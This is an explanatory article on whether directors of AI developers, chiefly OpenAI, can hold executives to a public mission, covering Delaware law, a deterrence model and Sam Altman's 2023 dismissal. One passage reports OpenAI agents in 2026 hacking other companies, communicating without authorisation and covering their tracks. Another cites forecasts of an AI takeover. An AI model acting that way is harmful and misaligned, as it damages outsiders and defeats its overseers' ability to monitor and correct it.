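# Board accountability at AI developers: whether directors can hold executives to a mission

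## Boards, executives and missions at AI developers

Board accountability at a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) is the directors' ability to hold executives to the company's declared purpose. In most businesses that purpose is to make money for the owners, and directors can judge a chief executive largely by the accounts. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its competitor Anthropic have also declared a public mission, which is roughly that advanced AI should benefit humanity. Both companies raise billions of dollars from investors who expect a return, and both have given the task of protecting the mission to people the investors do not choose (a nonprofit's board at OpenAI, a trust at Anthropic). Whether those people can protect it depends first on ordinary company law, which determines who has the power to dismiss whom.

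### How authority runs in a corporation

In a US corporation, the stockholders elect a board of directors, the directors appoint the chief executive and other senior officers, and the officers run the business. State law governs these relations, and Delaware's matters most here because OpenAI's founders, like those of many large American companies, incorporated there. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board either manages the "business and affairs" of the corporation or directs the people who do, unless the certificate of incorporation (the founding document filed with the state) provides otherwise. Every other state has an equivalent rule, according to the law-school text Open Casebook. Stockholders who dislike a business decision generally cannot reverse it, but they can replace the directors who made it.

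Holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, however, stockholders normally need cause. If one class of stock elects certain directors, only holders of that class can remove them without cause. Anthropic's founders used a separate class of stock to give their trust its board seats.

Directors are similarly free to remove executives. The bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers serve, and a board decision normally needs only a majority of the directors present at a meeting that more than half of them attend. On a board of six, four votes are enough, and no stockholder has to agree. This right, which comes from statute and the company's own documents, is the *legal power to remove* an executive. A *usable power to remove* is the ability to dismiss an executive and have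 the dismissal last, given how staff, investors and business partners respond. OpenAI's directors had the legal power in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in the post within days.

### Fiduciary duty and the business judgment rule

Directors exercise these powers on behalf of others and owe a fiduciary duty in return. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes how this works in an ordinary company, where stockholders put their capital at risk and directors, bound by this duty, decide what to do with it.

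Directors' duty has two parts, loyalty and care. *The Delaware Way*, an introduction on the state's website, explains that loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the best interests of the corporation and forbids them to use their position for personal advantage. Loyalty begins with making sure that the corporation acts consistently with its charter, which matters more when the charter names a public purpose. Care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. They need to read only what is material to the decision, but they should read management's papers critically. A court will find a breach of care only where directors were grossly negligent, and a company's charter may exempt directors from paying damages for such a breach, but not for disloyalty.

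Delaware judges also defer to directors on business decisions. Under the *business judgment rule*, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that proves unwise, if the directors made it in good faith and with due care and most of them had no conflicting interest in it. *The Delaware Way* lists the hiring and firing of executives among the decisions the rule covers. A board that mistakenly dismisses a good chief executive or keeps a bad one has therefore usually broken no duty, so directors who fail to use their power have little to fear from a judge.

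### Three legal forms

The form of the organisation determines whose interests this duty protects. The table sets out the usual position in Delaware.

| Form | Whom the directors serve | Who elects them | Who can sue them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | The corporation and its stockholders | Stockholders | Stockholders, often on the corporation's behalf |
| Public benefit corporation | The corporation and its stockholders, with a duty to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit | Stockholders | For a failure to balance, only stockholders who together hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less |
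| Nonprofit corporation with a charitable purpose | The corporation, in the light of its charitable purpose | Members, who are often the directors themselves | The state attorney general and the members; for most others the right is doubtful |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose legal form allows directors to put the public benefit ahead of profit but does little to compel them to. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to weigh the public benefit, but they owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from it, so someone harmed by an AI product cannot sue them for striking the wrong balance. Directors satisfy their duty to balance interests if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". At least every two years, they must report to stockholders on the objectives they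 set for the public benefit and how far the company met them, but the directors choose the objectives and the measures. The nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, writing in 2026 for The Conversation, likewise observed that the board decides how to weigh the interests.

Delaware has no separate nonprofit statute, so charities incorporate there under the same general law as businesses, with "members" in place of stockholders. The founding documents of Delaware charities typically make the directors the members (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz 2024, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*), so the board elects and removes its own directors. This protects directors equally from people who want to replace them to earn more money and from people who think they are neglecting the charity's purpose.

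### Why founders of AI companies wanted unusual forms

An ordinary corporation works tolerably well when the people who elect its directors also bear most of the gains and losses from what it does. When OpenAI announced its creation in December 2015, it described the possible benefit of human-level AI as hard to fathom and the damage it might do, "if built or used incorrectly", as equally hard to imagine (OpenAI, 2015). The founders expected nearly all of that benefit or damage to fall on people who held no stock, so they chose a nonprofit, which would build value "for everyone rather than shareholders".

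Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, set out the beliefs behind a choice of this kind. The founder thinks that a company should serve society at large, that directors appointed by investors cannot be trusted to do this, and that other people, with power to override the investors, can represent society instead. Fried and Reiter call these people "self-appointed mission guardians" and are sceptical of them because they answer only to themselves. The last of the founder's beliefs seems the hardest to defend. Even if investors will neglect outsiders, a handful of directors who choose their own successors may not look after them either.

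Foundations and trusts control some successful businesses, but Fried and Reiter argue that those businesses lack the same conflict between mission and investors. Patagonia and Bosch have no outside investors of the relevant kind. Novo Nordisk and Hershey do, but their controlling entities' missions largely coincide with the investors' interests. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that took investors' money while giving guardians a mission sharply at odds with those investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

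AI developers need those investors because the work is expensive. The donors who backed OpenAI in 2015, including Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. But the most striking systems needed the most computing power, and by March 2019 OpenAI planned to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). A charity cannot sell stock, and donors were unlikely to give that much.

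### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI worded its mission differently in several documents. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which has legal force, committed it to research, develop and distribute AI technology that would benefit the public. The Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published later, committed it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Not For Private Gain, *An Open Letter*). The founding announcement, as reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), included the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but in the version now on OpenAI's site the phrase ends at "as possible".

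In 2019 the founders kept the nonprofit and put a business under it, a partnership called OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which OpenAI called "capped-profit". The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds. It said it created a new structure because "no pre-existing legal structure we know of strikes the right balance".

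Aprill and her colleagues describe how OpenAI's structure separated control from money. The nonprofit controlled a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which managed OpenAI LP as its general partner. The investors and employees were limited partners, with a claim on profits but no right to manage. OpenAI LP held the majority of another subsidiary, in which Microsoft held the minority, and OpenAI GP LLC managed that one as well. The nonprofit's board therefore had authority over the whole enterprise, however much capital others supplied.

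Every investor and employee in OpenAI's partnership signed an agreement that the duty to the Charter came before profit, even at the expense of their own stake. The operating agreement of Microsoft's subsidiary included a warning that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only directors without one could vote on matters where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. These rules limited financial conflicts but did not keep executives off the board. In March 2019, three of the board's eight directors worked for OpenAI (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever). Another director, Reid Hoffman, had a charitable foundation that invested in the partnership.

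OpenAI's investors had no vote over its board. According to Fried and Reiter, the nonprofit's certificate made the directors its only members, with the exclusive right to elect and remove one another. Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no seat, and that neither it nor the venture capital firms could vote a director out. Confino's conclusion that the board answered "to no one" is right about investors but too strong as a statement of law. Aprill and colleagues explain that the Delaware attorney general could act to make the directors perform their duties, and that California's might have authority over charitable assets there. Microsoft's backing also gave it influence, because it supplied the computing OpenAI depended on and, as Confino noted, could threaten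 to withhold it.

The Charter describes OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" as a duty to humanity. Legally, the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes, and humanity had no way to enforce it. Aprill and colleagues consider the structure careful but warn that it would achieve nothing unless the directors fulfilled their duties.

How far anyone chose this arrangement for its merits is debatable. Fried and Reiter treat the guardians' power at OpenAI as inherited, because the organisation had started as a charity and could not easily stop being one. Tax law also favoured keeping the charity in control. Aprill and colleagues note that when a charity enters a partnership with investors and keeps control, a federal appeals court has presumed that the partnership mainly serves the charity's exempt purpose, so control helped to protect the tax exemption. But OpenAI's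 founders had picked the nonprofit form in 2015 because of its mission, and in 2019 they added protections that the tax rules did not require. OpenAI's charitable origins therefore explain why the board stayed in charge, but many of the terms of its control were deliberate choices. The capped-profit structure lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that left the nonprofit in control of a simpler for-profit company, as Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone*.

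### Overseeing, managing and advising

Directors oversee a company by approving its long-term plans, checking that management has policies for obeying the law and follows them, and appointing or dismissing the chief executive. Executives manage the company from day to day, deciding which system to train, whom to hire and when to release a product. They work full time and know far more about the company than most directors do. One person can do both jobs. Altman was both chief executive and a director, so he sat on the board responsible for judging him.

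Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, contrast ethics panels with boards of directors, which can replace senior executives. An ethics panel usually cannot force a company to do anything, and senior management can disband it if it sits inside the company. Google closed its external advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, amid protests over some of its members. Axon, which makes tasers, had an eleven-member ethics board for three years, until nine members resigned because the company had announced plans for taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them first. Their resignations drew attention to the plan, and such publicity is the main way people who can only advise can put pressure on a company.

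Schuett and colleagues identify one AI-related ethics board whose decisions bind the company, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule decisions about what may appear on Facebook and Instagram. Its authority comes from contract and is limited to those decisions, so it cannot choose Meta's chief executive. Under the Delaware Code, a board can delegate most of its powers to a committee of its members, so a safety committee made up of directors can give orders that executives must obey. A safety panel of outside experts may have a similar name, but without delegated authority it can only make recommendations.

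## The argument that a board must be able to dismiss executives

A safety panel that can only make recommendations depends on executives who are willing to listen. The case for giving a mission's guardians the power to dismiss executives starts from this weakness, and it has four premises:

1. Executives of AI developers take decisions that could cause severe and irreversible harm to people outside the company.
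2. Money, rivalry and personal ambition pull those decisions away from the mission.
3. Law and markets do not yet correct this adequately.
4. Advice, reports and promises bind an executive only if someone can remove him for ignoring them.

If all four are true, someone responsible for protecting the mission must be able to remove executives. In a corporation, the law already gives the board that power.

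Altman once endorsed much of this. Asked in 2023 whether the world should trust him, he said, "No one person should be trusted here," according to Fast Company Middle East. He said he held no shares with extra votes and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." He was offering the directors' power over him as a reason to trust OpenAI without having to trust him. Analytics India Magazine, which attributes the remark to a Bloomberg interview, also reports his belief that the board should in time be democratised to include all of humanity. The directors fired him in November 2023, but he soon returned. At Davos in January 2024, he recalled his earlier remark and said, "The board did that," Fortune (2024) reported.

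### Harm to people outside the company

Executives decide which AI systems to train, how to contain them during tests and when to release them. In the summer of 2026, failures during testing harmed outsiders. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods) hacked into other companies, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The most serious attack was on the software company Hugging Face. Nothing suggests that an executive wanted it, but executives are responsible for how their company tests its agents.

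These attacks are evidence of harm to outsiders, though a company can usually recover from a break-in. The evidence for irreversible harm consists of forecasts. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. Speaking for himself and not the foundation, Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thought a swarm of AI systems outside human control might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

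Many people think such forecasts are exaggerated. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two longtime critics of environmental alarmism, who claim no special knowledge of AI but have spent years examining predictions of catastrophe. They argue that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones and that the remedies are less sweeping than alarmed people think. They see little evidence that agents acted of their own volition in the Hugging Face attack.

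A weaker form of the premise survives this objection. An agent can damage somebody else's computers without having a will of its own, and the two critics accept that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage" and that companies and governments must deal with real risks. The remaining dispute is over how bad the worst case is and whether anyone could recover from it. If AI developers can cause only the kinds of harm that chemical companies or banks cause, the usual remedies of fines and compensation might be enough. If a harm cannot be undone, neither compensation nor dismissing the executive afterwards helps. A power to dismiss is then valuable only if it changes what executives do beforehand or if the board uses it early.

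### What pulls executives away from the mission

The best-known statement of this premise comes from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman. McCauley joined OpenAI's board in 2018, and Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University, joined in 2021. Both were "cautiously optimistic" that the company's structure could be a model for others. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, an essay for The Economist, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded from their time on the board that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

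Toner has since put more weight on competition between companies. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, a radio interview from September 2026, she described OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta as "locked in a race" to build a technology they consider inevitable and extremely powerful. She said all of them will say they want to build it the right way, but the public has to ask whether it can trust them when a competitor is close behind. In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, she said that in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google and other companies skipped internal safety procedures to launch a similar product quickly.

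Altman's own position seems to count against the part of the premise that concerns money. He held no shares in OpenAI and said in 2023 that he had enough money. An argument by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), lends this objection some support. He asked why people give money to nonprofits when they cannot check what they get for it. Someone who pays for food to be sent to a famine abroad, for example, will not see whether it arrives. The owners of a business could deliver less and keep the difference. A nonprofit may pay reasonable salaries, but it may not distribute its profits to the people who control it, so they gain less by cheating and the donor has some reason to trust them. The public similarly cannot see how carefully an AI developer tests its systems. On Hansmann's reasoning, a chief executive who owns no shares and works under a nonprofit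 board has less to gain from cutting corners.

But people also cut corners for reasons other than profit. In the same 2023 remarks, Altman listed an interesting life, impact and "access to be in the conversation" as things he wanted more of, and called them selfish benefits. A ban on distributing profits does not reduce these benefits.

In November 2026 Altman described a motive that may be even harder to restrain. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reports that a podcast host asked him why so many of OpenAI's early leaders had left. Altman replied that many people come to trust only themselves to build this technology, because so much is at stake. An executive who believes this can break a safety promise without feeling greedy or disloyal, since he thinks the world will be safer if he wins. Altman was talking about other people, but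 the description could fit the head of any AI company, including Altman himself. He also said it had been a mistake to hold no shares, because it had confused people.

Altman defended competition in the same interview, arguing that several AI companies with somewhat different approaches are much better for the world than one person, company or country with too much power over everyone else. He may be right, and the premise could still be true, because competition can stop any single company from dominating while pushing all of them to move faster.

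A better objection is that executives sometimes resist the pressure to depart from the mission. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed its latest model over safety concerns and paused testing and training, which Toner called a good decision. These steps followed months of incidents, so they are weak evidence of what the company would do without such incidents. Still, they show that executives do not always give in. The argument for a power to dismiss executives requires only that they tend to give in, because outsiders cannot tell in advance which ones will resist or for how long.

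### Whether law and markets already correct them

Toner told SRF that hardly anyone currently controls these powerful companies, which is an exaggeration if taken literally. A company whose agents break into someone else's computers can expect lawsuits and perhaps prosecution, and a company that frightens its customers may lose them. KJZZ reported that after the attacks of summer 2026, OpenAI reviewed its agents' activities and notified the affected organisations. Its managers evidently cared about the company's reputation or its legal position, and probably both.

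Supporters of a board's power to dismiss executives reply that lawsuits and customers put the least pressure on a company where the possible harm is greatest. Courts award damages after the harm has happened, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Customers have little reason to abandon a product that works well for them but endangers others. Company law also gives the people harmed no claim against directors who weighed their interests badly.

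Governments could change this, but in the autumn of 2026 the US government was leaning towards letting AI companies regulate themselves. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's latest dismissals of staff exposed the risks of that policy. Koch has worked inside an AI company and helps whistleblowers, so he is hardly neutral, but the policy's supporters also describe it as self-policing.

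Law may also lag for some time because, as Toner told her radio interviewer, no settled science exists for developing advanced AI safely and all the companies are improvising. A legislature can set a limit for lead in drinking water because chemists can measure lead and doctors know what it does, but nothing comparable exists yet for an AI agent's tendency to break rules. This strengthens the case for having people inside the company who can judge each decision as it comes. It also makes their job harder, since directors have no more settled science to go on than legislators do. If governments learn to regulate AI well, boards that can dismiss executives will matter less than they do now.

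### Why advice and promises need a sanction

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued that where managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, organisations tend to survive only if different people handle *decision management* and *decision control*. Decision management means proposing a course of action and carrying it out, while decision control means approving the proposal and checking the results. In a large corporation, the board has the highest level of decision control, including the right to hire and dismiss senior managers and set their pay.

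A chief executive who could ignore the board's refusal and keep his job would be both making decisions and approving them, even if approval were formally the board's job. Fama and Jensen's theory seems to apply with more force to an AI developer with a mission, since the worst consequences of its decisions would fall on people who are neither managers nor owners. But Fama and Jensen also relied on the threat of takeover to keep corporate boards in check. A badly run company's share price falls, and someone may buy the company and replace the board. Nobody can buy a nonprofit in this way, so the theory supports giving its board power over executives but gives little reason to expect the board to use that power well.

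People who advise an executive or review his decisions but have no power over him are in a weak position, and OpenAI's history contains two disputed examples. One comes from Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, who testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she said Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". If she is right, a chief executive could get round the reviewers by making a single false statement to a colleague.

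In the other example, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn of 2026. According to KJZZ, they alleged that the company had punished them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outside researchers, and they warned that former colleagues were now afraid to do the same. OpenAI denied this and said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who warn an executive usually work for him and have no power to remove him, while he can dismiss them.

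The premise is still too strong, because people can bind an executive without being able to remove him. Meta's Oversight Board binds Meta's executives when it rules on content. Courts enforce contracts against companies whose executives keep their jobs. A board can cut an executive's bonus or take a project away from him. Many executives also keep promises because they think they should.

Most of these cases involve a sanction in the background. Suppose a committee has the right to halt the release of an AI model and the chief executive releases it anyway. The committee can complain, and the board can reduce his pay, but if he keeps defying them, they will have to dismiss him or give way. A company that defies a court faces fines and, eventually, seizure of its property. A conscientious executive needs no sanction, but a mission needs protection mainly from executives who are not conscientious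 or have stopped being so. A more accurate premise is therefore that advice and promises reliably bind an executive only if someone can impose a serious loss on him for ignoring them. Inside a company, the most serious such loss is dismissal.

### A model of deterrence

A simple model shows what the threat of dismissal can and cannot do. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that an executive is considering a breach of the mission, such as skipping a safety test to beat a competitor, and cares only about what happens to him. The threat of dismissal deters him when

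detection probability × removal probability × his loss > his gain.

The detection probability is the chance that the board finds out about the breach. The removal probability is the chance that, once the board knows, it dismisses him and the dismissal lasts. His loss is the money, influence and reputation he would lose along with the job, measured on the same scale as his gain.

For example, an executive might lose 100 if removed and gain 20 from a breach that the board has a 0.5 probability of detecting. If the probability of removal after detection is 0.1, his expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5, which is less than 20, so he goes ahead. If it is 0.6, his expected loss is 30 and he holds back. The threshold is 20 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 0.4, so with these numbers the board must be more than 40% likely to remove him after discovering the breach in order to deter him.

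| Situation | Detection | Removal | Loss | Expected loss | Gain | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board seldom acts | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 20 | No |
| Board usually acts | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Board would always act but never finds out | 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 20 | No |
| Executive can easily start again elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30 | 9 | 20 | No |
| Breach could win the race | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | 30 | 50 | No |

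Because the quantities multiply, a board that learns nothing about what executives are doing cannot deter misconduct, however great its legal power. Toner says that OpenAI's board was close to this position. She learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and in NBC San Diego's *Former OpenAI board member explains why CEO Sam Altman was fired* she accused Altman of years of withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events and in some cases lying. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, have rejected the former directors' account of events. If Toner's account is accurate, the board could fire Altman, as he had said, but that power gave the public very little protection.

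The removal probability is also lower than the bylaws suggest, because the directors must vote to dismiss and the dismissal must last. If they are 80% likely to vote for it but only a quarter of such dismissals last, the removal probability is 0.2 and the executive in the example expects to lose 10, too little to deter him. (This assumes that he loses nothing if the dismissal is reversed.) Altman's return is the obvious example of a reversal, but there is now another. In November 2026 the board of the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated its founder, Jensen Huang, as chief executive five days after its chair had ruled out his return, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*. Peck (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that President Trump had urged the board to bring him back.

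An AI executive may lose less from dismissal than most chief executives would, because he may expect investors to finance his next venture. Several of OpenAI's former leaders now run competing companies. In the fourth row of the table, his loss is only 30. Even if the board were certain to remove him once it found out, his expected loss would be only 15, so the board could deter him only by also getting better at finding out.

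The condition does not include the harm to outsiders. This can help the public when an executive has little to gain from causing an enormous harm, because a threat that is easy for the board to make may be enough to prevent it. It works against the public when the executive stands to gain a great deal. Someone who believes that a breach will let him build the most important technology in history, and that nobody else can be trusted with it, may value the breach more than anything a board can take from him. If his gain is above 100, even the certainty of being caught and removed will not stop him. The board then needs some way to block the decision itself, such as control over whether a model is released.

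The model also leaves out mistakes. Suppose the board is 30% likely to dismiss an executive who breaches the mission but 15% likely to dismiss one who respects it, because directors misjudge him or dislike him for other reasons. The breach then raises his risk of dismissal by only 15 percentage points, and his expected loss of 15 is again less than his gain of 20. Directors who dismiss people erratically therefore deter breaches less than their record of dismissals would suggest, and they need to be able to tell a breach from an honest disagreement.

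Besides using the power of dismissal as a deterrent, a board can remove an executive so that someone more trustworthy makes the next decision. This was closer to what OpenAI's directors said they were doing. Their public statement, quoted by Fan and Nguyen, said they removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which hindered its work. Toner later explained that the directors could no longer believe what he told them. Replacing such an executive can protect the mission even if no threat would have changed his behaviour, provided that he does not return and his successor is better.

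### Whether regulation should replace the board's power or support it

Although Toner and McCauley had used the power of dismissal themselves, they argued in their essay for effective regulation rather than stronger boards, and called on governments to begin building it at once. However good a company's intentions, they wrote, "without external oversight, this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable" (quoted in TIME, 2024). According to The Decoder, they also objected that OpenAI had withheld the report of a law firm that reviewed the dismissal and cleared Altman.

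Their conclusion supports the premise that promises need a sanction, since they say OpenAI's mission became a promise that nobody could enforce. But it undermines the belief that a board with the legal right to dismiss executives will be able to impose that sanction, because OpenAI's board already had this right when it failed. The premise makes the power to remove executives necessary for internal oversight but not sufficient.

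It is less clear how far the lesson extends beyond OpenAI. Toner and McCauley wrote that if any company could have governed itself successfully while developing advanced AI, it would have been OpenAI. Its structure was unusual, but by Toner's own account the directors depended on an executive they could not believe, and a board with better information might have done better. OpenAI's failure is therefore good evidence that legal power alone is not enough, but much weaker evidence that no company can build a board that works.

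Regulation weakens the premise in one respect. If a public authority could stop a dangerous release or punish the executive responsible, executives would have a reason to heed advice even if the board had no power over them. The state could also hold the power to remove executives. US courts can already bar people who commit securities fraud from serving as officers or directors of listed companies, and a legislature could create a similar penalty for executives who deceive a safety regulator. Someone who thinks boards are ineffective could therefore accept the whole argument for a power of removal and conclude that it should belong to the state.

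The two kinds of oversight would probably work better together. In her SRF interview, Toner asked for companies to disclose what they do and what risks they see, and for independent auditors to test their systems and check their claims. These disclosures and audits would inform directors as well as officials. In the model above, raising the detection probability from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the removal probability a board needs from 0.4 to 0.25. Officials cannot attend every meeting where a company decides what to train, and a fine on the company falls mainly on its stockholders. A regulator must also rely on directors to remove an executive who ignores its orders, unless the law lets the regulator do so itself.

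## OpenAI in November 2023: a dismissal that did not last

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board. No court or regulator had stepped in, and the investors who wanted him back had no vote. The directors still had all their legal power when they gave way, so the law does not explain their defeat.

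### Legal power and usable power

Delaware law gives boards broad power to remove executives. In one Delaware court opinion, three directors had suspended and later dismissed a chief executive, partly because he had long resisted the board's oversight. He proved at trial that he was good at running the business and that the directors had not acted because of problems with the business. The judge still ruled for the directors, who had acted in good faith and were entitled to consider more than business results.

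That power is usable only if the dismissal lasts. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, draws a related distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. If the superior finds out, she imposes her own choice. If she does not find out, she usually does better to accept the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are reasonably close. If the superior finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. For example, if a board learns enough to decide for itself 20% of the time and the chief executive learns enough 90% of the time, the chief executive controls 0.8 ×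 0.9 = 72% of decisions, although the board has the right to make all of them.

This model fits the period before the dismissal, when OpenAI's directors depended on Altman for much of what they knew. It fits the dismissal less well, because the directors overruled him and people they could not command then refused to go along with it. To use its power to remove an executive, a board therefore needs enough information to make the decision and enough cooperation to carry it out. Employees can resign, investors can withhold money, and a business partner can hire the person the board has just dismissed.

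### Five days in November

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023, but Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year. Three of the remaining six worked for OpenAI: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without notice or a formal meeting. That took four votes, so Sutskever and the three independent directors could act only if all four agreed.

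The directors dismissed Altman at about noon in California on 17 November. He learned of the decision on a video call minutes before it took effect, and Microsoft had little more warning. In that day's announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the directors said a "deliberative review process" had found that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no example, but said they had lost confidence in him. They named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive and anticipated "a seamless transition". They also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as an employee. Fortune (2023) reported that he quit within hours in protest at Altman's dismissal. Three senior researchers also resigned.

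On Saturday the directors were already discussing Altman's return. They reportedly agreed in principle to reinstate him and resign, but let a deadline pass without doing so. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati and two other executives, Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap, pressed for a new board. Instead the directors replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, who held the job for two days. Murati had also held it for two days and had spent them campaigning to bring back Altman and Brockman, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

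After Shear's appointment, dozens of employees announced they were resigning. On Monday 20 November, Microsoft hired Altman to lead a new AI research team, with Brockman and the three researchers who had resigned. The same day, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. In total, 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed it. Sutskever signed it too, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

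The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Thrive and Microsoft reportedly pressed for Altman's return.

The directors agreed on 21 November to take Altman back. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without board seats, and Altman accepted an internal investigation. In messages to staff that OpenAI published on 29 November, Altman said the company had not lost "a single employee" or customer. He thanked Microsoft, which had been "ready to welcome all of us", and said it would get a non-voting observer on the board. Taylor promised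 an independent review, and the share sale went ahead.

### What the directors had been told

In November 2023 the public had little more than the board's statement to go on. The evidence behind it came out over the next two and a half years, much of it through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It included a 52-page memo by Sutskever. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, one or more of the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots after he told them of his concerns. The memo's first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he feared that Altman would make the discussions "disappear". A separate memo criticised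 Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote in March that she had taken her own concerns about Altman's leadership to the board in the weeks before the dismissal. Her evidence therefore reached the directors both directly and through Sutskever, and a director who treated these as two independent sources would have been too confident.

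Sutskever did little to check what he had been told. One passage concerned Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Murati had told Sutskever about it, relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap. Another section covered what appears to be the incident Murati later described under oath, in which Altman allegedly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon, whose opinion was in dispute, and did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. He named several people the directors might want to interview but did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. Asked why he had not spoken to some of them himself, he said it had not occurred to him. He believed Murati at the time and never said that she had been wrong, but he told the lawyers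 questioning him that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The directors also had their own experience of Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports testimony from Zilis that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the directors. In interviews in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that two executives had shown directors evidence of lying and manipulation.

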